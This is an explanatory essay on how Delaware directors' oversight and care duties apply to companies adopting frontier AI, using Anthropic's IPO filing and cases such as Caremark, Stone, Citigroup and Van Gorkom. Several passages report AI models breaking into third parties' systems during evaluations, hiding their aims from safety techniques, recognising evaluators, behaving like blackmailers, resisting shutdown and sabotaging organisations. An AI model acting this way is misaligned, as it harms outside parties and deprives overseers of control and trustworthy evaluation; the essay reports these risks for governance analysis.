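# Directors' duties when a company adopts AI whose developer warns of catastrophe

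## What directors owe a company

Directors' duties are the obligations that company law places on the members of a company's board. They govern how much directors must find out before committing the company to something, what they must monitor afterwards, and when they must personally pay for a loss. Many kinds of companies now run part of their business on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time and the agents built on them. Some developers who sell it warn publicly that the technology could cause mass death or very large-scale damage, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included such a warning in a securities filing. The adopter, the company that uses the model in its own business, did not build the model and can see little of how it works. Its directors are still accountable for the decision to use it, under rules that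 judges developed long before such products were sold.

### The board and its duties

Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Every American state has an equivalent rule, according to the teaching text Open Casebook. In practice the board hires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves the rest to officers and employees. Shareholders do not run the company, but they elect the directors and can usually vote them out.

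Delaware law matters because American courts govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. More than two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* credits the state's flexible statute, its specialised Court of Chancery, its lawyers and its quick filing office. The Division has an interest in promoting Delaware, since business taxes and fees bring the state about $2 billion a year. But the court does attract companies, because its judges have written most of modern American corporate case law and a board's lawyers can usually find a decision close to their problem.

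Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. They do not owe these duties to customers or the public, so a stranger injured by a company's AI agent may be able to sue the company but cannot sue its directors for breaching them.

The duty of care requires directors to make decisions with adequate information and reasonable attention. They need to read only what is material to the decision, but they must read it critically. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. A court reviewing a board's care considers how much time the directors had, what they read, how hard they questioned it and whether they took advice. It intervenes only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful director would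 do.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. A director breaches it by taking a secret profit or by acting in bad faith. Bad faith means knowingly failing to carry out one's duties, not merely carrying them out poorly. A director who has the company break the law for profit acts in bad faith, even if all the profit goes to the shareholders.

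Delaware's courts also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that protects informed, disinterested, good-faith decisions even when they turn out badly. William Allen, then chancellor and head of the Court of Chancery, explained the rule in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Even if a judge finds a decision "stupid" or "egregious", he wrote, the directors are not liable if they reached it by a rational process or in an honest effort to serve the company. He reasoned that investors who spread their money over many companies want each of them to take risks that a prudent individual might refuse, and that directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would stop taking those risks. This argument has a limit, because diversification protects an investor against the failure of one company but does little against a catastrophe that damages all of them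 at once. Allen had no reason to consider such a case, and his rule contains no exception for it.

The remaining piece is exculpation. Section 102(b)(7) of the same *General Corporation Law* lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware companies routinely adopt one. (Some other countries are less forgiving, and there carelessness can be enough.)

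Suppose a chemicals company keeps solvent in a warehouse whose sprinklers do not work. An engineer's report on the sprinklers reaches the board on the morning of a meeting, but nobody opens it. The board approves a larger stock of solvent, the warehouse burns and the company loses $80 million. A court might well find gross negligence, but if the charter has an exculpation clause, the directors pay nothing. Now suppose the directors did open the report, learned that the fire code requires working sprinklers, and agreed to put off dealing with it until the annual results were out. The fire and the loss are the same, but these directors acted in bad faith because they knew what they had to do and chose not to do it. The clause does not protect them, and the company can claim the $80 million from them personally.

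Officers, the senior managers who run the company from day to day, have slightly less protection than directors. Since 2022 a charter clause may protect them too, but only against some claims, as Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022) explains. The company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can still recover damages from them. A careless chief technology officer can therefore be liable for damages when an equally careless director would not be.

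### Caremark and Stone: the oversight duty

The directors in the sprinkler example had a report, but much of what goes wrong in a large company never reaches the board. Caremark International was one such company, with about 7,000 employees in ninety branches. It supplied growth hormone, infusion therapy and other treatments outside hospitals. Federal law forbade it to pay doctors for referring Medicare or Medicaid patients, but it could lawfully hire doctors as consultants or fund their research. It had such arrangements with doctors, including some who prescribed its products. In 1994 a grand jury indicted the company, alleging that it had paid a Minneapolis physician more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone drug. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid roughly $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise.

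The two sides had already agreed to a settlement that included a new compliance committee and some undertakings but no money. Allen only had to decide whether it was fair, and he never found anybody liable. He thought the settlement was fair because he considered the claims "extremely weak". Lawyers had told the board that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. The outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and management had repeatedly revised its guide to doctors' contracts.

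The opinion became famous for what Allen said about oversight in reaching that result. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had written, in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a system of "espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen refused to read this as permission for directors to wait until they had cause for suspicion. He wrote that they must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that gives them timely information about its legal compliance and business performance. They can use their business judgment to decide how detailed the system should be. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at a reasonable system, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

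Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter*, with Holland (2006) writing for the full court. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank with some 600 branches in the south-eastern United States. Two swindlers had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme that defrauded more than forty investors. At least one employee was suspicious, but the bank did not file the suspicious-activity reports required by federal law on time. In 2004 AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties, reportedly the largest of their kind. The Treasury's financial-crime bureau concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

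The shareholders still lost, because the KPMG consultant's report they relied on in their complaint showed that the company had a compliance system. The report described an officer responsible for the subject since 1998, a compliance department of nineteen people, an annual presentation to the board and a quarterly review by a board committee. The shareholders also conceded that no red flags, or warnings of law-breaking, had reached the directors. Although the system had failed, Justice Holland held that the complaint confused a bad outcome with bad faith.

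*Stone* fixed the form in which courts have stated the oversight duty ever since. Directors breach it in either of two ways:

- they utterly fail to put any reporting system or controls in place; or
- they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from news of risks and problems.

In both cases the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. This standard is harder for shareholders to meet than the one in *Caremark*, where Allen treated the matter as one of care and spoke of directors who "should have known" of violations. Holland moved it to the duty of loyalty, which made a breach harder to prove but much more expensive for the directors, because exculpation does not cover breaches of loyalty.

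A company adopting frontier AI would have about the oversight AmSouth had if it named an officer for AI, its board heard from that officer once a year, and a committee received a quarterly review. Its directors would probably be safe from a claim that they had no oversight system, even if the system worked badly. Directors who let AI agents control payments or machinery without arranging for reports on how the agents behaved would be much more exposed, especially if the risk were mission-critical, meaning so central to the business that the board itself must have a way to monitor it. *Stone* is less helpful on the developer's warning. It is hard to say whether a general statement that a technology could cause catastrophe is a red flag for a particular customer. Allen also wanted reports on business performance, but he spoke of liability for losses from breaking the law, and an adopter might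 suffer a disaster without breaking any.

Officers owe the duty as well. The Delaware Court of Chancery settled this in January 2023, in a suit that accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of consciously ignoring red flags about sexual harassment. Duane Morris' *Clarity at Last?* quotes the court as saying that an officer's duty covers matters "within their areas of responsibility". At a company adopting AI, the duty would therefore extend to whoever runs the deployment. Although an officer's duty is narrower, ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks* describes a later case, over bookkeeping at the scooter maker Segway, in which the court refused to make officers easier to hold liable than directors and dismissed the claim.

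### Why most cases end early

A director who breaches a duty injures the company, so the claim belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether to bring it, but boards seldom sue their own members. Shareholders can therefore bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

Before shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, they must ask the board to sue, a step called demand, or show with specific facts that asking would be futile. They usually argue that demand is futile because the directors face a substantial likelihood of being held liable and so cannot judge the request impartially. Since 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court has required judges to assess each director individually and excuse demand if at least half of the board could not decide impartially.

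Where a charter has an exculpation clause, directors face a real likelihood of paying damages only if they acted disloyally or in bad faith. The hardest question therefore comes at the pleading stage, when the court assumes that the shareholder's factual allegations are true. The judge must decide whether those allegations suggest that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. No witness has testified by then. The shareholder has only public records and whatever board papers the company has had to hand over, and board minutes rarely record the directors' own bad faith. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), written after an August 2026 ruling about Boeing's board, concludes that a complaint needs "fairly extreme facts" to survive.

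The McDonald's suit shows how the demand requirement works. In January 2023 the court found the claim against the head of human resources adequate. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that on 1 March the court found no adequate claim against the directors and dismissed the suit. Because the directors faced no serious liability themselves, the board could decide whether to pursue the former officer.

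Some complaints survive a motion to dismiss. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Delaware courts seemed more receptive to them for a number of years, and in February 2026 Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reported a new example, at eXp World Holdings. But a judge who allows a case to proceed decides only that the allegations would be enough if true, and the parties usually settle before anyone tests them. On the *duty of oversight* page of Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman suggests that the claim against Meta's leadership in July 2025 was perhaps the first against a public-company director to reach trial. The first oversight trial to be completed concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell and ended in late March 2026, almost thirty years after *Caremark*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery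 Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). The surviving cases are therefore better evidence of what a judge might regard as bad faith than of what directors end up paying.

### No decided case on AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, by the WilmerHale lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026). The CLS Blue Sky Blog listed no such decision as of November 2026, so it appears that none has been made since.

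The first court to hear an AI oversight claim will have little but precedent to work from. Congress has passed no general statute on how a company must govern its AI, and section 141 of Delaware's corporation law does not mention reporting systems or red flags; judges derived the oversight duty from the board's general role. WilmerHale's *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, the firm's summary of its lawyers' article, therefore starts from the established principles. It adds that people often cannot tell why a model behaved as it did, which makes it harder to monitor the model beforehand and diagnose problems afterwards.

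Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, wrote in June 2026 that a decision to deploy AI itself triggers the oversight duty, and that directors' exposure to personal liability begins before the tool is in use. The first claim is fair where the AI will do important work, but the second goes too far, because *Stone* requires a conscious failure and a claim for damages requires a loss. Meson is more convincing in adopting Pierluigi Matera's view that AI changes the evidence by which directors show good faith, but not the legal standard.

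The two founding cases on directors' duty of oversight, which involved Caremark and AmSouth, are an awkward fit for a company adopting AI. In both, the authorities accused the company of breaking an existing law through its employees, and the company paid a known sum. An adopter's board has a warning from its supplier about an event that has never happened, and the company may not be breaking any law. No single precedent has all of these features, so a court would have to reason from several.

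## Anthropic's prospectus and what a customer's board now knows

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, on 26 October 2026. A company must file an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Most of the document is the prospectus, which describes the company's business and its risks. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later with newer accounts. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all.

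Every company that goes public lists its risks, but Anthropic's list is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) gives the fullest quotation of the best-known sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems or let them act with much autonomy. This is an acknowledged catastrophic risk, meaning that a developer has itself publicly stated that its technology could cause mass death or damage on a very large scale.

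Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors, but its customers can read it too. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and about 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

### Three kinds of exposure

A board can do little with a general warning of catastrophe until it knows how the loss would reach its own company. Take a freight company whose AI agents assign lorries to jobs. It has three kinds of exposure:

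- Own-use exposure: the company's own use of the AI goes wrong. An agent sends a tanker of chemicals to a depot that cannot store them.
- Supplier exposure: the developer fails, withdraws the model or loses the right to supply it. The agents stop, and the staff who used to assign lorries by hand have left.
- Society-wide exposure: a catastrophe strikes society at large. Somebody uses AI to shut down the power grid, and the company's lorries stand idle along with everyone else's.

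The same event can belong under more than one heading. If the freight company's own agent caused the blackout, the blackout is best classed as own-use exposure, because the company's decisions led to it.

### When the adopter's own use goes wrong

Most of Anthropic's specific warnings fall under own-use exposure. The company wrote that as AI systems act with less oversight, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It named three possible causes: misalignment (the model pursues something other than what people intended), errors in specifying the objective, and self-preserving behaviour.

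Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one incident in which a model found a password, logged in as an administrator, gathered more login details, changed the system's settings and opened one person's private data. Anthropic reported no sign that the models had pursued any goal outside their assigned tasks or tried to escape oversight. An adopter should take limited comfort from that, since it too intends to deploy a model that keeps to its task. If its agent did the same to a client's network, the client would complain about the intrusion whatever the agent had been trying to achieve.

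Anthropic doubts that monitoring AI agents will always be a sufficient precaution. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that the models now get round some safety techniques more successfully than before, for instance by hiding their aims or actions, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". According to Mills, the company also warned that agents might work faster than human reviewers can check, and that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are "incomplete" and have already been circumvented.

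In an earlier draft, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic also wrote that a model may be aware of its evaluators' efforts, which limits how well they can assess its safety. It added that some capabilities might come to light only after release, once they had caused a serious incident (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). An adopter has far fewer means of testing a model than Anthropic has, so it can hardly expect to do better. But it does control which systems the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

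Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, suggests that this control matters a good deal. One of the four threats it assesses is sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considered two extreme cases. It thought such harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed whatever they did. If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, much as senior engineers do, it thought the harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and the monitoring. It rated the actual risk as "very low but not negligible".

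A board could reasonably cite that rating in its defence, but the rating has weaknesses. Anthropic was writing mainly about AI developers and governments, and it admitted that it knew less about how others used its models than about its own use. The assessment centred on Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since. The reasoning behind the rating is less dated, and it implies that a company that removes human review to save money moves closer to the situation Anthropic considered dangerous.

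### When the supplier fails or the model disappears

An adopter can also lose a model that works well. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated it a "supply-chain risk". A defence contractor that had rebuilt its engineering around Claude would have had good reason to worry. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection.

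Anthropic also warned that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models had caused no harm. Keeping a second supplier in reserve would protect an adopter against the Pentagon dispute, but possibly not against new regulation, which would probably bind both suppliers.

Anthropic's own safety rules could also interrupt supply, because a developer that keeps to such rules may have to delay or restrict a model its customers were counting on. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The November amendment, as Rijo reports, added that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a further amendment on 10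 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Bankruptcy looks less likely, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. Some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and it warned that a default on certain obligations could trigger other defaults and endanger its access to computing. A shortage of computing power is a more immediate concern for customers, and Anthropic listed among its risks that it might be unable to "adequately serve" them.

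### When the catastrophe strikes everybody

The sentence about existential risk belongs under society-wide exposure, as does Anthropic's statement that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. The company also said that attackers had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that AI could concentrate wealth and power enough to "destabilize the geopolitical order". Outside the filing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away.

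A company cannot avoid this exposure by declining to buy Claude. An engineered pandemic would close its offices either way, and one customer's fees have almost no effect on what the frontier developers build. All the customers together do have an effect, because their fees fund much of the work, but no director is legally responsible for what thousands of companies do jointly. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company that adopts AI have no such duty, and for them a society-wide catastrophe matters mainly as something the company might have to survive.

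Anthropic also warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to pay after a catastrophic AI incident. An adopter whose own agent caused such an incident would be competing for the same insurance money, even for losses its policies did not exclude.

### What other developers acknowledge, and what California requires

A board that changed suppliers would still face such warnings. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the statement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds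 of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, sets out capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that undermine human control.

Those are company policies, and a company can rewrite its policy. California has made part of the subject compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the Act a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

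- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The Act applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

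SB 53 places none of these duties on adopters, but its definition is useful to them because its thresholds, fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, are so low. That is the scale of a bad industrial accident, and one company's agent might cause it by itself. The Act also mentions loss of control by the user, who will often be the adopter. Anthropic's Risk Report uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definition to separate documents. A board that takes "catastrophic risk" to mean only extinction will therefore overlook catastrophes that could start within its own company.

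### What a risk factor is for

SEC rules require a company selling shares to describe the material factors that make them a risky investment. The company also has its own reason to be thorough, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one it needed. The company has very few defences, though its directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. If the shares collapse after an AI disaster, a clear warning in the prospectus makes it much harder for investors to argue that the company misled them.

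Courts accept such warnings as a partial defence under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which recognises that specific warnings can keep a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. Congress created a stronger statutory protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. A company can still mislead investors if it warns that something might happen when it already has, as a federal appeals court held in 2021 in a case about a security flaw at Google's parent, Alphabet.

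For the board of a company adopting Anthropic's AI, the S-1's statements about what "could" happen are weak evidence of how likely it is, because adding a possibility takes little effort and leaving one out might be expensive. Its statements about what has happened deserve much more weight. Anthropic had no legal reason to invent the four models' intrusions into other people's systems or the circumvention of its safeguards, and it had good reason to report them accurately. The cover of the amendment carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

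A claim of bad faith depends on what the directors actually knew, and publishing a warning does not by itself prove that they knew of it. A shareholder would need a board paper, minutes or an email showing that the warning had reached them. But directors whose company pays Anthropic millions of dollars a year would have trouble claiming that they had never heard of it, given the coverage it received.

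But the board's knowledge is more specific about some exposures than others. On own-use exposure, it is fairly specific: models of this kind have broken into outside systems, and monitoring may miss things. On supplier exposure, the board knows of a particular dispute and which court it is before. On society-wide exposure, it knows only that a well-informed company thinks a catastrophe is possible, with no date or mechanism that the board could act on. Whether any of this amounts to a red flag is harder to say, but the general sentence about humanity is the least likely to qualify.

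### Candid warning or cautious drafting

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning" and said Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. The filing's length supports her, with 69,800 words of risk factors against 15,600 in Meta's, and so do the unflattering incidents it discloses. A lawyer might reply that one would expect a long filing from a company with an unfamiliar technology and tens of billions of dollars of shares to sell. Many of the warnings end with the standard prospectus wording that the event could adversely affect the business, even when the event is the end of humanity.

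Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He points out that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. The sentence on existential risk supports this, since it begins "Concerns have been raised" without committing Anthropic to a view on whether they are right. Anthropic's staff have been blunter elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote in September that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

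Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair description of any prospectus, but it matters to customers too, because Anthropic did not write this one to help them decide how to use the product.

Candour and legal caution probably both shaped Anthropic's S-1, in different places. Lawyers' caution explains the number of warnings, and the wish to sell shares explains the mild tone of the gravest one. A board would be wrong to conclude from the S-1 that the risk is either high or low. It can rely on the incidents the S-1 describes, but it needs other sources to judge the likelihood of anything worse, including Anthropic's risk reports and outside evaluators.

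### What the contract leaves with the customer

A board can learn more about who would pay for losses from the developers' contracts than from their warnings. Under their standard business terms in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud each limited their liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. None promised that a model's output would be accurate, and the customer had to judge whether it was fit to use.

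Suppose a manufacturer pays $1.2 million a year for a model, and an agent running on the model overrides a temperature limit and causes an $80 million fire. Under terms like these, the manufacturer could normally recover at most $1.2 million, or 1.5% of the loss, and it would first have to show that the developer was legally at fault.

The developers were more generous only on intellectual property. They promised to defend and indemnify business customers (cover their losses) against claims that the model or its output infringed someone's copyright or other intellectual property, usually without applying the general cap. In return, the customer had to indemnify the developer against some other claims, such as claims over use that broke the developer's rules. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the S-1 discloses uncapped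 indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. An adopter may therefore have strong protection if it is sued over a copied paragraph, but almost none if its agent breaks into a hospital's records.

A liability cap also binds only the parties to the contract, so a stranger injured by an agent can try to sue both Anthropic and the adopter. The adopter is a natural first defendant because it chose the task and gave the agent its access. Anthropic evidently expects some such claims. *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, in Free Press Journal, reports that the September draft warned of large and unpredictable claims over what Anthropic's agents do for users, and of uncertainty about the company's contractual protections.

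A company's exposure to its supplier also depends on its contract. Under its terms for schools, Anthropic may end a customer's access "at any time at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse. A business that runs its warehouses on a model needs to know whether its own contract has a similar clause, how much notice it would get, and whether it could appeal.

Large customers do not have to accept standard terms, and Anthropic expects the Pentagon dispute to lead some of them to ask for more protection. A board could ask management which protections the company requested, which the developer refused, and how large a loss the company would then bear alone. Minutes recording the answers would be better evidence of good faith than minutes recording that the directors noted the risk of human extinction.

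## Citigroup: the decision to take a risk

A board can read a developer's warnings, work out how much of any loss the company would bear under the contract, and adopt the model anyway. If the decision later costs billions, shareholders will argue that the directors had been warned. Citigroup's shareholders unsuccessfully made that argument about the American housing market.

### What Citigroup's board could have read

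Citigroup, a bank, had about $55 billion tied up in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. About $43 billion of that was in the supposedly safest slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling lower-rated securities, many of them backed by mortgages, and selling slices of the income that are paid in a set order. Citigroup had also promised some buyers that they could sell their CDOs back at the original price, so it could have to take back risk that it seemed to have sold.

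House prices levelled off in late 2005 and then fell. In December 2007 the bank took on $49 billion of assets from seven affiliated investment funds that could not repay their debts. The next month it announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

Much of the shareholders' eighty-six-page complaint listed public warnings. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw signs of a speculative bubble in housing. A year later Ameriquest, a leading subprime lender, announced it was closing all 229 of its retail offices. Another lender went bankrupt in February 2007, rating agencies downgraded subprime bonds in July, and two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed in August. Citigroup kept buying subprime loans, acquiring $2.7 billion of them in March and September 2007, some from Ameriquest.

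### Why the oversight claim failed

At the pleading stage of *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Chandler (2009), then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed every claim but one.

Citigroup's charter had an exculpation clause, so the shareholders had to allege bad faith. They could not say that the board had no reporting system, because their own complaint described an audit and risk committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. They therefore had to show that the directors had knowingly ignored what they learned. They relied on the public warnings, which in Chandler's view showed a worsening market and no wrongdoing inside Citigroup. He wrote that the warnings were at most evidence of bad business decisions.

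The remaining argument was that the bank had lost a fortune, a working system would have prevented the loss, and so the directors must have neglected their duty. Chandler rejected this because a board can judge a risk correctly and still be unlucky. Suppose one board accepts a risk of ruin that it correctly puts at 1 in 200, and another accepts a risk that it also puts at 1 in 200 but that is really 1 in 5. If both companies are ruined, a judge sees the same estimate and the same outcome in each case. To tell the boards apart, the judge would have to redo the estimates knowing the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

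In a footnote, Chandler added that if directors were liable for failing to foresee the crash, they might also be liable for failing to bet on it.

He still required boards to watch for crime, with systems that would alert directors to fraud. Two weeks earlier, the same court had let a suit go ahead over alleged fraud by senior managers at the insurer AIG. But he thought a duty to monitor business risk, the chance of losing money on a lawful activity, was "fundamentally different", because a court enforcing it would have to decide how much risk was too much. It made no difference that most of the directors were on the risk committee and counted as financial experts.

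The financial crisis hit many companies at once, a case that Allen's diversification argument did not cover. Chandler still made no exception for it. He wrote that a company's losses, "even catastrophic losses", are not in themselves evidence of misconduct.

Chandler dismissed the claims over the bank's subprime losses but allowed one about pay to proceed. Charles Prince, the departing chief executive, was to receive $68 million, plus an office, an assistant and a car with a driver for up to five years. Chandler could not tell what the bank had got in return, so the payment might have been waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would think it fair.

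### Goldman Sachs and the question left open

Chandler allowed that some set of facts might support a claim for failing to monitor business risk. Glasscock (2011), in *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*, said that the Court of Chancery had never settled whether such a duty exists, and he left the question open. Goldman's shareholders complained that paying staff a share of revenue encouraged them to gamble with shareholders' money, but Glasscock dismissed the suit. If the duty did exist, he wrote, a shareholder would have to show either that the board knowingly had no system for monitoring risk or that it knowingly ignored signs of employees taking risks that were improper on their face. Risks that merely looked "bone-headed" afterwards would not be enough.

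Anthropic's sentence about existential risk has much in common with Krugman's column. It is public and general, and it concerns no particular customer. The intrusions by Anthropic's own models are closer to home, since an adopter would be running models of the same kind. But they too are evidence of a hazard in a lawful product, and not of misconduct at the adopter. A board that knew about all of them could still adopt the model without acting in bad faith, provided the planned use was lawful. (When a technology failure turns into a legal risk is the subject of the SolarWinds and Marriott cases.)

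The warnings also matter because the business judgment rule protects a board's decision only if the board was informed. A warning too general to count as a red flag may still be one the directors should have read.

### Trans Union: a decision without information

Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, which made most of its money leasing railway cars. In September 1980, as he approached retirement, he suggested to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, or about $690 million. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had asked his controller only whether a buyer who borrowed most of the price could repay the loan, largely out of Trans Union's own cash, and had not found out what the company was worth.

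A week later Van Gorkom called the directors to a Saturday meeting without telling most of them what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, said that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, and no director asked him why. After two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

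In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Horsey (1985) held for a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court that these directors had been grossly negligent, although nobody accused them of dishonesty. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The premium over the market price did not help them, since they believed that the market undervalued the company. They also could not rely on what they learned over the next four months to show that they had been informed on the day they made the decision.

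To be informed, directors must consider "all material information reasonably available to them" before they decide. The word "reasonably" limits the burden, because directors do not have to consider information that nobody has. Horsey did not require an outside valuation, and thought that a company's own managers were often better placed to provide one. He faulted the directors for not asking the few questions that would have shown how little the $55 figure meant. Romans's study had tested whether a buyer could finance the deal, not what the company was worth.

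A board considering frontier AI can easily make the same mistake with a benchmark score. The score measures how a model did on somebody else's test tasks, but the board needs to know how an agent will behave with access to the company's payment system.

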